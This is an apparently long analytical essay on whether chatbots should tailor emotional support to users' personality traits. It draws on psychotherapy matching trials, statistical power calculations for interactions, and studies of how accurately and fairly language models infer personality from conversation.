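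The benefit for teenagers came from tailoring treatment to the individual, which had an effect of 0.32. Assigning groups of teenagers to treatments by their characteristics had an effect of 0.01. One study in the review suggests that such benefits may take time to appear. Its researchers assigned young people to a cognitive or an interpersonal programme according to their risk factors for depression. The matched group did no better than the standard group when treatment ended, but was doing better 18 months later.

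### Algorithms and track records

Researchers can also match patients to treatments using past results instead of a theory. A program searches the records of earlier patients for combinations of characteristics that went with better results in one treatment than in another, then recommends a treatment for each new patient.

Nye and colleagues describe one such program from 2020, which Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne developed to choose between cognitive-behavioural therapy and counselling for depression. In past records, 62.5% of patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment improved substantially, compared with 41.7% of those who received the other one. But nobody had used the recommendations to assign these patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records didn't show. A randomised trial was needed to test the result.

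Of the 17 trials in the adult review, only the 2022 trial by Delgadillo and colleagues personalised treatment with a fully statistical model. Another trial, by Lutz and colleagues, combined recommendations at the start with adjustments during treatment. Patients did better overall only if the program had given a clear recommendation for them, which fits the earlier point about confidence thresholds.

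In one trial from the teenage review, an algorithm predicted how each teenager would respond to each of two treatments. The two predictions correlated at .79, so the teenagers predicted to do well in one treatment were mostly those predicted to do well in the other. The trial found no advantage for the matched group. An algorithm can therefore predict well and still be useless for matching, a problem Cronbach had already raised about intelligence tests and school curricula.

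The most impressive result comes from matching patients to therapists instead of to therapies. *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 218 patients and 48 therapists at six clinics in Cleveland. The researchers first used results from at least 15 of each therapist's earlier patients to assess how well the therapist treated 12 kinds of problem, including depression, sleep and substance misuse. They then randomly assigned new patients either to a therapist whose record suited their problems or to one chosen in the usual way, by factors such as availability and stated expertise. Neither patients nor therapists knew which method had been used.

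Matched patients improved more on a broad measure of symptoms and functioning (d = 0.75) and on general distress (d = 0.50). The therapists did not change how they worked, but the same therapist had better results with patients whose problems suited the therapist's track record.

The benefits are surprisingly large given how similar the two groups' assignments were. About 59% of the matched patients went to a therapist with no special strength in their main problems and no known weakness in any area. About 64% of the comparison patients, by chance, also met one of the trial's definitions of a match. For most patients, then, matching meant avoiding a therapist with a poor record in some area. A larger trial should check whether such a small change in assignments produces such a large benefit.

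The researchers did not use personality to match patients with therapists, and they did not measure whether the successful therapists were warmer or blunter than the others. The trial supports matching by how each therapist's earlier patients had fared, which the researchers relied on because therapists tend to overestimate their own strengths. A developer could similarly record which styles were followed by better results for which kinds of problem, and use those records instead of a theory about which style suits worriers. The developer would need to measure whether users were better off later, which is harder than collecting a rating at the end of a chat.

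### How far matching "mostly failed"

Attempts to assign people to a type of therapy by characteristics measured beforehand mostly failed. The two alcohol trials together studied nearly 2,500 people, and the few matches found in the American trial did not reappear in the British one. Sociopathy, the personality trait that seemed most promising for matching, made almost no difference to which treatment worked. But the British trial could retest only some of the American results, so it is too strong to say that the matches on alcohol dependence and long-term social support failed to replicate.

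Fitting treatment to a person's problems and needs seems to bring a small average benefit, and the therapist-matching trial suggests that the benefit may sometimes be large. These approaches used information about what was troubling the person and what had worked before, so their success supports personalising help more than it supports using personality to do so.

Researchers have run too few proper trials of matching a therapist's manner to the client to conclude that it fails. The reactance studies favour matching, though probably by less than their headline figures imply, and they concern how directive a therapist should be, not how comforting. None of the trials tested whether people high in neuroticism do better with more reassurance, which is the first rule that designers of trait-tailored chatbots tend to write.

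## Why matching mostly failed, and whether that carries over to language models

Researchers have offered five main explanations for the poor record of matching, and they have different consequences for chatbots. If personality hardly affects which treatment suits a person, a language model gains little by estimating it. If the trials were too small, a company with millions of users could find effects that the trials couldn't detect. If therapists hid the differences by adjusting to each client, the consequences for chatbots depend largely on how well a model adjusts to each user. Researchers may also have matched the wrong things, or had too many possible matches to try. Several of these explanations could be partly true.

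### Perhaps there was little to find

People may not have large, lasting differences in which treatment suits them. The UKATT Research Team takes this possibility seriously because the four therapies in the alcohol trials, though based on different theories, worked about equally well on average. The therapies may have shared the ingredients that mattered, or clients may have already decided to change and needed only a credible treatment as an occasion to do so. In either case, the distinctive parts of each therapy did little for anybody, so matching clients to therapies would not have helped much. Similarly, the student with the thesis defence might benefit mainly from stopping to describe the problem, and would then do about as well with either reply.

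Researchers can check part of this without measuring any trait. If therapy helped every patient by the same amount, it would shift all the scores and leave their spread unchanged. If it helped some patients more than others, the spread would usually grow. *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects in Trials on Psychotherapy of Depression* (Kaiser et al., 2022) pooled 306 trials with 51,853 patients and found that the variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 9% higher in the treated groups than in the control groups. If a patient's benefit is unrelated to how they would have fared without therapy, the variance in the treated groups equals the variance in the control groups plus the variance of the benefits. The benefits then have a variance of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.3, in units of the control group's standard deviation, which is 3 or 4 points on the depression scales in these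 trials.

People probably do benefit by different amounts, but the extra variance doesn't show that personality is the reason. Severity, the therapist's skill, missed sessions or events at home could all produce it. Even if a trait correlated with benefit at .3, a patient one standard deviation higher on the trait would gain only 0.09 standard deviations more. The trials also compared therapy with a control condition, so the patients who gained most from one therapy might have gained most from any other.

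Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis*, explain that finding which characteristic makes a treatment's effect vary requires data on individual patients. They reanalysed a trial of online cognitive-behavioural therapy in which depression scores after four months varied less in the treated group than in the control group (standard deviations of 11.2 and 13.5). The treatment had helped the most depressed people most, which drew the scores together. When the team adjusted for depression at the start, more than half of the difference in variance disappeared. The variances alone could not have shown that initial severity explained much of the pattern.

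Equal variances can mislead too, because they can hide differences in how patients respond to treatment. Siegel, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials*, describe two trials of a drug for binge eating that seemed to help only patients who would not have improved on a placebo, yet the spread of results was nearly the same with and without the drug. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* adds that the spread of scores on a depression scale depends partly on their average, so researchers who ignore this link can confuse a difference in averages with a difference in spread.

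Internet and app programmes for depression give a different result from face-to-face therapy. In *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects in Internet- and Mobile-Based Interventions for Depression*, Terhorst, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) analysed 102 trials with 19,758 participants and found no extra variance overall, though benefits seemed to vary more among people with severe depression. Like chatbots, these programmes reach people through a screen, but most used fixed modules rather than conversation.

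There is a little evidence from chatbots. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a break-up. The researchers planned to test whether its benefit depended on attachment anxiety, a lasting tendency to fear rejection, or attachment avoidance, a lasting discomfort with closeness. Neither made a significant difference (p = .165 and p = .664). Men and younger people appeared to benefit more, but the researchers examined those differences only afterwards. As with the therapy trials, the non-significant results may mean that these traits don't affect the benefit or that the study was too small to detect an effect.

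### Perhaps the trials were too small

Interactions are much harder to detect than average effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, shows why with a short derivation. Suppose that N people take part in a trial, half of them in each of two treatments, and that scores within any group have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is then as follows for the difference between the two averages:

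√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To look for an interaction, researchers also divide people evenly by a trait, which leaves four groups of N/4. They work out the difference between the treatments among people high on the trait, do the same among people low on it, and subtract one from the other. Four averages now contribute error, and each comes from half as many people:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people. Gelman gets to 16 times as many by assuming that a typical interaction is half as large as the average effect, which multiplies the sample size by four again.

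A trial has 80% power if it would detect a real effect four times in five, which requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The smallest difference of differences that a trial can detect with that power is therefore 2.8 × 4σ/√N, or 11.2σ/√N. For the British alcohol trial, which had 742 clients, this is about 0.41 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of differences of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 12,500 people.

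The UKATT Research Team nevertheless says that its trial could detect an interaction about as easily as a difference between treatments, which it puts at less than 0.25 standard deviations. The two calculations agree, because the team assumed a full crossover, in which clients high on some characteristic do better in the network therapy by an amount δ, and clients low on it do better in motivational therapy by the same amount. The team then compared all the well-matched clients with all the badly matched ones. With only two groups, the standard error is 2σ/√N, so a trial of 742 people can detect a δ of about 0.21. But the difference of differences is δ − (−δ), or 2δ, which is again about 0.41.

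The claim of adequate power therefore holds for a symmetrical crossover but overstates the trial's power to detect other patterns. If the network therapy helped isolated clients by 0.2 standard deviations and made no difference to the rest, the trial would have had just over a one-in-four chance of detecting this. The team used exact scores instead of splitting clients into two halves, which would have raised that chance somewhat, but the loss of clients by the twelve-month follow-up would have lowered it.

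These figures also limit how large a benefit from matching the trials could have missed. With two groups of equal size, matching can improve the average result by at most a quarter of the difference of differences, compared with giving everyone the treatment that is better on average. It reaches that maximum only when each group does better on a different treatment, by the same amount. The table applies both formulas to the two alcohol trials, ignoring the American trial's small losses at follow-up.

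| Comparison | People | Smallest difference of differences detectable with 80% power | Most that matching could then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| British trial, all clients | 742 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| British trial, at twelve months | about 616 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Project MATCH outpatients, two of the three treatments | about 635 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Project MATCH aftercare patients, two of the three treatments | 516 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
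| A trial built to detect 0.1 | about 12,500 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

The alcohol trials could therefore have missed many interactions, but they probably did not miss any single match that would have improved average results by much more than a tenth of a standard deviation. A clinic might reasonably ignore a smaller gain, given the cost of assessing everyone, but it might still interest a chatbot developer, because changing a chatbot's tone costs almost nothing.

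Low power also helps explain why early studies looked so promising. If a study has 80% power for an average effect and the interaction is half as large, its power for the interaction is 10%. The few studies that find a significant interaction then overestimate it more than threefold on average, because an estimate must be unusually large by chance to reach significance. In a 2023 follow-up, Gelman warns that researchers can use interactions to avoid accepting that their main result has failed. If journals preferred positive results, small matching studies could show large effects that shrank or vanished in big trials.

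If trials missed interactions only because they were too small, pooling many trials should reveal them. *The Contribution of “Individual Participant Data” Meta-Analyses of Psychotherapies for Depression* (Cuijpers, Ciharova and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten analyses that combined patients' original data, typically from about a dozen trials and 1,900 patients. Six found that therapy worked better for people who were more depressed at the start, but none found that gender, education or relationship status affected how well it worked.

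Cuijpers and colleagues argue that the negative results are informative because these analyses had high power. By the formula above, though, 1,900 people are enough to reliably detect a difference of differences only if it is about 0.26 or larger. Most of the analyses also compared therapy with a control group rather than with another therapy, and the review names no Big Five trait among the characteristics. One analysis did compare an online programme with and without a human guide. People with mild depression did equally well either way, and people with more severe depression did better with a guide. This is another ordinal interaction, but it involves severity of depression rather than personality.

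A developer whose chatbot has millions of users could overcome the problem of sample size, because it can easily find 12,500 participants and test each one more than once. *How many participants do I need to test an interaction?* (Sommet, Weissman and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that statistical power rose by 75% with a mixed design, in which each participant experiences some of the conditions being compared. A chatbot could reassure a worrier on some evenings and offer a plan on others. Therapists can't easily give the same client two courses of treatment, because the first may change the client permanently.

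Errors in measuring the trait, however, make an interaction harder to detect. If a model's estimate correlated at .5 with a user's true neuroticism, the measured interaction would be half as large as the real one, and the trial would need four times as many people, or about 50,000. Many companies could run a trial that large too. But a larger trial would only make a small interaction easier to detect, and matching on it would still help people very little.

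### Perhaps therapists erased the differences

Kramer and Stiles offer an explanation for why matching failed, which is that therapists already adjust to their clients. They argue that these adjustments not only add noise to a trial but also tend to "defeat differential treatment effects". A therapist who sees a client getting worse changes something, whichever treatment the client is in. Treatment manuals don't prevent this, because they tell therapists to use their judgement, build rapport and choose from a range of techniques. Therapists therefore keep altering the treatment in response to how the client is doing, usually for the better.

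Therapists' adjustments to their clients could hide a real interaction, as an invented example shows. Suppose that anxious clients would score 6 out of 10 with a gentle approach and 4 with a directive one, that calm clients would show the reverse, and that half of the clients are anxious. Therapists then notice that some clients are doing badly and make up part of the shortfall by becoming gentler or more directive.

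| How much of a mismatch therapists repair | Score of well-matched clients | Score of mismatched clients | Gain from matching, compared with one approach for all | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 × |
| Half | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 × |
| Three-quarters | 6 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 16 × |

If therapists repair three-quarters of each mismatch, the trial needs 16 times as many people to find the interaction, and the gain from matching in advance shrinks to a quarter. As the table shows, the therapist adjustments that supporters of trait-tailoring sometimes cite as a reason to disregard the failed trials also reduce the benefit of matching. The people in those trials may really have differed in what they needed, but matching them by questionnaire would still have added little because their therapists were already finding out what each person needed.

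This account risks explaining any result, because therapists can be said to have adapted when a trial finds no interaction and presumably not to have adapted enough when it finds one. To test it, researchers have to specify in advance where interactions should be large. The natural prediction is wherever the helper can't adapt, so fixed computer programmes should show bigger differences between people than live therapists do.

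Terhorst and colleagues found the opposite, with extra variation in face-to-face therapy and none overall in the programmes. They suggest that standardisation may explain the contrast, though they note that their study can't establish causes. Programmes with human guidance also showed no more variation than those without it. These results are evidence against the idea that everyone benefits alike because therapists adjust their approach. They are weaker evidence about matching, because each trial compared a treatment with a control condition. The published variances might not reveal whether two programmes each help everyone about equally or help different people.

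*Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (Mehta, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) compared a highly structured cognitive-behavioural therapy with a more flexible psychodynamic one among 254 patients and 59 therapists in a Dutch trial. The therapist accounted for 10 to 16% of the variation in outcomes in the flexible therapy, but only 2 to 6% in the structured one. This suggests that some therapists adjust to their patients much better than others, because if therapists generally used their freedom well, it should have mattered little which one a patient saw in the flexible therapy. However, the difference was statistically significant on just one of three measures, and the two therapies differed in much besides flexibility.

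This is consistent with Kramer and Stiles, who say that the quality of responsiveness may vary from one therapist to another. On their account, matching in advance should then help most when the helper is bad at adjusting. Researchers could test this by recording how well each therapist adjusts and checking whether a mismatch harms clients more when their therapist is worse at it.

Chatbots would allow a better experiment because developers could instruct the same model to keep one style in some conversations and adapt freely in others. That would be hard to ask of a therapist facing a distressed client. If therapists' adjustments hid real interactions, traits should matter more in the fixed-style conversations. If traits matter equally little in both, the explanation is wrong for chatbots and less plausible for therapy. The experiment would have eight groups instead of four, so the standard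 error would double again, to 8σ/√N. Detecting a change of 0.1 in the interaction would take about 50,000 people.

### Perhaps researchers matched the wrong things

The alcohol trials matched people to whole therapies, not to a therapist's manner. Anxious clients might have benefited from the gentleness of one therapy but disliked its exercises, and the two effects could have cancelled out. If so, matching should work better when researchers vary one narrow feature at a time.

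Some evidence supports this. Stiles and colleagues observe that most of the interactions reported by 1998 involved narrow components of treatment. In one study they cite, paradoxical instructions, which ask people to do deliberately what they are trying to stop, worked better for procrastinators high in reactance. Other researchers matched anxious people to muscle relaxation or muscle tension based on how strongly they reacted physically. The reactance studies and the better results from personalising components fit the same pattern. The previous explanation fits too, since a therapist who must deliver one specific instruction has less room to repair a mismatch.

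Of the five explanations, this is the most favourable to trait-tailoring, because a chatbot can keep the advice constant and change only its manner. However, many of the early component studies were small, so Gelman's warning about exaggerated interactions applies to them. Two whole therapies also differ in far more ways than two tones of voice, so if choosing between therapies hardly mattered, choosing between tones may matter even less. Repetition might make up for this, since someone could encounter the same tone in hundreds of conversations. Therapy trials that never varied tone alone can't settle the question. If researchers did match the wrong thing, their failures are weaker evidence about chatbots, as successes would also have been.

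Matching is also difficult because there are so many possible combinations. In 1991, Beutler counted nearly one and a half million for the first choice of treatment alone. Kramer and Stiles point out that including decisions within sessions, such as timing and phrasing, would multiply that number many times over. The UKATT Research Team suggests that matching on single characteristics may be too simple and that matching on whole profiles might work better. For example, an impulsive, anxious person with supportive friends may need something that none of those facts would suggest alone.

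This is hard to refute, because after any failure there are more combinations to try. The number of combinations is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because researchers don't need a separate trial for each one. They can use a statistical model to estimate how each characteristic contributes, then predict results for combinations that rarely appear in the data. That works only if the contributions can mostly be added together. If every combination is a special case, evidence about other people wouldn't help with a new one, and a general rule about worriers would be useless as well.

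A developer could test far more combinations than any clinic, but would also find far more false matches. If none of 1.5 million matches were real, testing each one at the 5% level would still produce about 75,000 false positives. The usual remedy is a much stricter threshold, which would require about five times as many people for a comparison between two halves of the users. Rare combinations are a bigger problem, since even a popular chatbot may have few users with a given profile who ask for help with the same trouble. Any match found this way would need to be tested again on people whose data were not used to find it.

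### From the clinic to the chatbot

A developer can remove two of the obstacles that therapy researchers faced, because it has enough users to detect tiny interaction effects and can vary manner alone. But the outcomes it can easily measure, ratings and return visits, are less suitable. Someone who returns every night may be getting useful help, or may be no better and still looking for it, so a system that optimised for return visits could do harm. Similarly, a large experiment could establish that worriers rate reassuring replies higher without showing that reassurance helps them cope.

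Better measurement is possible but takes longer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers asked them whether they would take personal troubles to an AI, a human or both, to see whether the experience changed their choice. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users of personalised models and measured closeness, over-reliance, how much people disclosed, and regret. Neither study tested whether a style suited a trait, but a matching trial could borrow their methods. In the thesis example, a researcher would need to ask the student a few days later how the defence went.

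Such a trial would also have to account for help that participants get elsewhere. A student who dislikes a chatbot's manner can switch to another or call a friend, which would repair a mismatch much as an attentive therapist does. *Tailored to you* adjusted for one source of such help, participants' use of other chatbots, and the results of its planned analyses held up. In a matching trial, though, this adjustment could hide part of the effect if people used other chatbots more because their assigned style didn't suit them.

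The therapy results may not carry over to language models, which differ from therapists in relevant ways, such as how easily they change their manner. But most of the differences that favour tailoring by trait also favour responding to each message. A model that can follow a personality profile can also change course when a user writes that the last reply didn't help. The more fully it corrects each mismatch this way, the less a profile can add. A fair test would therefore compare a trait-tailored model with one that already responds well to each message, rather than with one that gives everyone the same stock sympathy.

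The user's circumstances may also matter more than their traits, as supporters of responsiveness argue. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concludes that no static model of a person's preferences can capture the effects of urgency, stress and confidence.

Traits might still help when the model has little other information. At the start of a conversation it has perhaps one line to go on, and a user who gets an unsuitable first reply may leave before it can do better. Therapists rarely lose a client after one sentence. *PACIFIC* (2026) gives some reason to think that traits carry usable information. It asked language models to predict what a user would prefer, given only the user's preferences about other subjects. The models were right 46.25% of the time when those preferences reflected a mixture of traits, and 82.5% of the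 time when they reflected the same trait as the question. But *PACIFIC* selected the relevant preferences beforehand, which a chatbot would have to do for itself, and people's preferences are an imperfect guide to what helps them.

The therapy record therefore justifies scepticism until direct evidence arrives. Over decades, few plausible matching rules survived a large trial, and the rule that worriers need more reassurance is plausible in the same way. A developer should expect it to add little to a model that already responds attentively, and should not adopt it on theory alone. But nobody has tested this rule, and the therapy trials could not have detected small gains, which might still be worthwhile because changing a model's tone is so easy. If a large experiment found that, days later, worriers had coped better after reassurance and other users had coped better after a plan, and a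 second experiment with new users found the same, that would outweigh the failures of Project MATCH and its British successor.

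## Profiling users: accuracy, privacy and consent

Tailoring emotional style to a personality trait depends on judging the trait correctly, and language models have so far done this poorly from ordinary conversation. Researchers usually have people fill in a personality questionnaire, give a model something they said or wrote, and check how closely the model's scores match the questionnaire answers. The results depend heavily on what the people were talking about.

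### Consistent scores that don't match the person

In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four models transcripts of 555 interviews in which American adults described recent emotional and social experiences. Of these adults, 518 also had usable scores on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire from the same session. The highest correlation for any trait was .25, between GPT-4.1 Mini's conscientiousness scores and the participants' own. Llama 3.3's direct scores for extraversion and neuroticism correlated negatively with the participants' answers, so they were slightly worse than random numbers.

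The team also sorted the scores into low, moderate and high bands. The models put between 23% and 49% of people in the right band, depending on the trait, model and prompt. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, never rose above .11. The models gave too few low scores, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

Yet the scores were highly repeatable. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 50 of the transcripts three times, with the segments in a different order, and its trait scores had reliabilities between .81 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect consistency. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, called this "test-retest reliability" and a key strength. But the model was rereading the same words, whereas psychologists normally use that term for testing the same person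 on two occasions, which helps to show that a score reflects something lasting.

This kind of consistency doesn't guarantee any accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake every time. One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model scored their extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the participant's own answers gave a score of 2. A developer who checked the estimate by running it again would probably have got another high score and felt reassured. Low repeatability does limit how accurate a score can be, because a score that changes at random can't correlate strongly with anything.

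Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo and Settanni (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro score two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. When scores were combined over several periods, the two models' ratings correlated at .58 to .83, depending on the trait. Scores from different times correlated at .44 to .60. But the combined scores correlated with the users' own answers at only .18 for neuroticism and at most .31, for openness. The models may have detected a lasting habit that differs from the trait, as when someone who posts only when things go wrong looks anxious year after year.

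Some of the shortfall in the interview study may come from its methods. A ten-question questionnaire measures five traits only roughly, which lowers any correlation with its scores. But even if half the variation in those scores were error, correcting for it would raise the correlation of .25 only to about .35. The team also removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts, using a software library whose standard list includes "I" and "not". If the team used that list, "I am not worried" became "worried", and the models may have done worse than they would have with the full text.

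### Better results from better questions

GPT-4 inferred personality much better when it could steer the conversation. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot and then complete a 60-item questionnaire. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions.

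| What the chatbot had to do | Average correlation with self-report | Range across traits and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the user's Big Five traits without letting them notice | .443 | .245 to .640 |
| Get to know the user | .218 | .066 to .373 |
| Be a helpful assistant | .117 | -.004 to .209 |

The same model read the same number of messages in each case, so the large difference came from what it had asked. The bottom row is closest to how most people use a chatbot, and its correlation is about a quarter of the top row's. Peters and colleagues note that longer or repeated conversations and better prompts might raise all three figures.

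In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) tested a guided interview in which Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each participant, four for each trait. One, for example, opened by asking the person to describe a recent mistake and how they had handled it. Gemini's scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at .38 for agreeableness, .44 for neuroticism and .58 for extraversion. But only 33 people took part, so the true correlation for neuroticism could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .7.

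Participants rated the model's profile and the questionnaire's profile as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. Since the two profiles agreed only moderately, these ratings are weak evidence that either was right. A user who says "that's so me" may just find the description plausible.

These studies differed from the interview study in at least two ways: their questionnaires were five or six times as long, and so more precise, and the successful chatbots asked about habits and preferences as well as recent events. An account of one week mostly describes states rather than traits. Material that people produce freely can also be informative. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues report in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* that scores from seven commercial models converged with self-reports when people recorded their stream of thought or kept daily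 video diaries.

The better results came from 20 guided conversations, which take users much longer than a ten-item questionnaire. This is a drawback for trait-tailoring, because supporters hoped inference would spare users from filling in questionnaires.

### Ordinary chat logs

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 users and trained a program to label each user low, medium or high on each personality trait. The program beat guessing in several cases but not all. When it read chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy for extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, for example, the program would be right about 48% of the time. Most chats, however, are about work, homework or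 recipes.

*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the program's predictions were at most 61% accurate. It did well on agreeableness and emotional stability but poorly on conscientiousness, and it did better with longer histories. So chats contain some information about personality, and a company with years of them has more data than any of the experiments above. How much better 61% is than guessing depends on the share of users in the largest of the three groups, because a program could score well by putting everyone in that group.

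The logs were recent, but the researchers analyzed them with an adapted version of RoBERTa, a text classifier from 2019 that is far smaller than a current chatbot. A 2026 model might do better, though none of the studies described here tested the strongest 2026 models on ordinary chats. But a better model can't recover information that a request for a recipe doesn't contain, and Peters and colleagues' results suggest that the content of the conversation is a large part of the problem.

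Models also estimate their own accuracy poorly. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which GPT-4's confidence ratings for personality scores were unreliable, and asking for them made the scores worse. The Zurich Model system relies on such ratings to decide when to adapt its style. The paper also reviews a study of 155 Czech participants in which romantic partners and outside raters both judged personality better than GPT-4 did. In the paper's own tests of five models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, no combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable. Adding detailed trait descriptions made the models too likely to label a trait as present.

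*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) inferred personality-style profiles from public collections of chat logs, including WildChat, the source of the PersonaEmp users. It cautions against treating the profiles as reliable assessments of a particular user, and reports only averages for large groups. Tailoring emotional style to a user's inferred traits relies on such individual assessments.

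### What a wrong guess costs

A correlation can be turned into a rate of mistakes. Suppose that a user's true trait Y and the model's estimate X both follow bell curves centred on zero, and correlate at r. Then:

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z

Here Z is random error unrelated to X. If we plot every user on a chart with X across and Z upwards, the points spread out equally in all directions from the centre. The line X = 0 separates the users whom the model places above the median from those it places below. The line Y = 0 separates the users who really are above the median from those who are below. The two lines cross at the centre at an angle of arccos(r), and the model is wrong about everyone in the two opposite wedges between them. Those wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the circle, so the chance of placing a user on the right side of the median is:

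1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = .25, the model is correct about 58% of the time. Suppose that, compared with a standard style, the right style helps a user as much as the wrong one harms them. The average gain is then 58% minus 42%, or 16%, of what a perfect judge of personality would achieve. With r = .5, the model is correct two times in three, and the average gain rises to a third of what a perfect judge would achieve.

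| Source of the estimate | r | Right side of the median | Share of the benefit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant chats, average trait (Peters and colleagues) | .117 | 54% | 7% |
| Facebook posts, neuroticism (Marengo and Settanni) | .18 | 56% | 12% |
| Interviews, best trait (Zhu and colleagues) | .25 | 58% | 16% |
| Guided conversations, neuroticism (Matšenas and colleagues) | .44 | 65% | 29% |
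| Hypothetical better system | .5 | 67% | 33% |

This may be too pessimistic, because it weights mistakes about people near the average as heavily as mistakes about people far from it. If the benefit of the right style grows in proportion to a person's distance from the average, most mistakes affect people for whom style hardly matters. The share of the benefit that remains is then equal to r, or 25% when r = .25 and 50% when r = .5.

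It may also be too optimistic, because a wrong match can do more harm than a right one does good. In the invented crossover example, giving everybody the practical style would produce an average coping score of 6, compared with about 5.7 for a model that was right 58% of the time and 5.8 for one that was right two times in three.

A cautious model could tailor its style only for users with extreme trait estimates. In that example, it had to be more than 75% sure that a user was high in neuroticism. With r = .25, it could be that sure only about users whose estimates were more than 2.6 standard deviations above average, roughly one in 220. With r = .5, about one in eight would qualify. At today's measured accuracy, a threshold that protects users from bad guesses would therefore exclude almost all of them from tailoring.

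### Mistakes that fall on particular groups

The calculation treats mistakes as random, but models' judgments can also be biased by dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave three models 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as calmness, politeness and intelligence. The African American English versions generally scored lower on the good traits and higher on the bad ones. Many of the differences were small, but the difference in how articulate the tweets seemed was .59 to .69 standard deviations. Differences grew when the models saw both versions side by side. Further training reduced some gaps and widened others.

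Calmness and politeness are close to low neuroticism and high agreeableness in the Big Five. If the Zurich Model system took a user's dialect as a sign of low agreeableness, its rules would make it respond more coldly to their distress than to the same message in standard English. The models in the dialect study rated single tweets and were mostly small or old, so a current model with more of a user's messages might do better. Developers would have to test for this bias, because an individual user couldn't tell that someone else was getting a warmer reply.

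Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found similar associations in ten open-weight models. They compared how likely each model was to describe a speaker with good or bad adjectives as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin generally fared worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than the American standard for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal, which matters for a chatbot that offers companionship. However, the researchers measured probabilities inside the models, which may not affect their replies. A language model also wrote the Nigerian versions of the sentences, which two native speakers then checked.

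Culture, sex and age can distort a profile too. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated who they were and had Llama 3.3 infer traits such as country, sex and age from the remaining messages. It inferred country and sex much better than chance, but it misclassified half of the women as men and half of the Pakistani users as people from other countries, often the United States or Britain. It didn't correctly identify the age of any user aged 45 or over. Its explanations showed that it made these errors because it associated technical questions with men, fluent English with Americans and modern interests with young people. The study didn't measure personality, but a model that relies on such shortcuts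 to infer sex and age may rely on others to infer temperament.

Peters and colleagues compared the accuracy of their personality estimates by age, sex, race, education and income, and found only a few significant differences. This is somewhat reassuring, but they call it preliminary because the groups were small and broad, with everyone who wasn't white in a single category. None of these studies compared disabled users with others. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025) comes closest, as it examines how well GPT-4o captures personality differences between people with and without depressive symptoms. Other disabilities could also mislead a model. Someone who types with difficulty may write in short, blunt phrases, which a model could record as coldness.

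### Labels that outlast a bad week

A wrong impression does more harm if a system stores it. Suppose a student writes to a chatbot every night in the fortnight before their thesis defence, and the chatbot saves a note that they are anxious and need reassurance. After finishing the degree, the student asks for comments on a job application. If the chatbot still acts on the note, it might soften its criticism, and the student would not know why.

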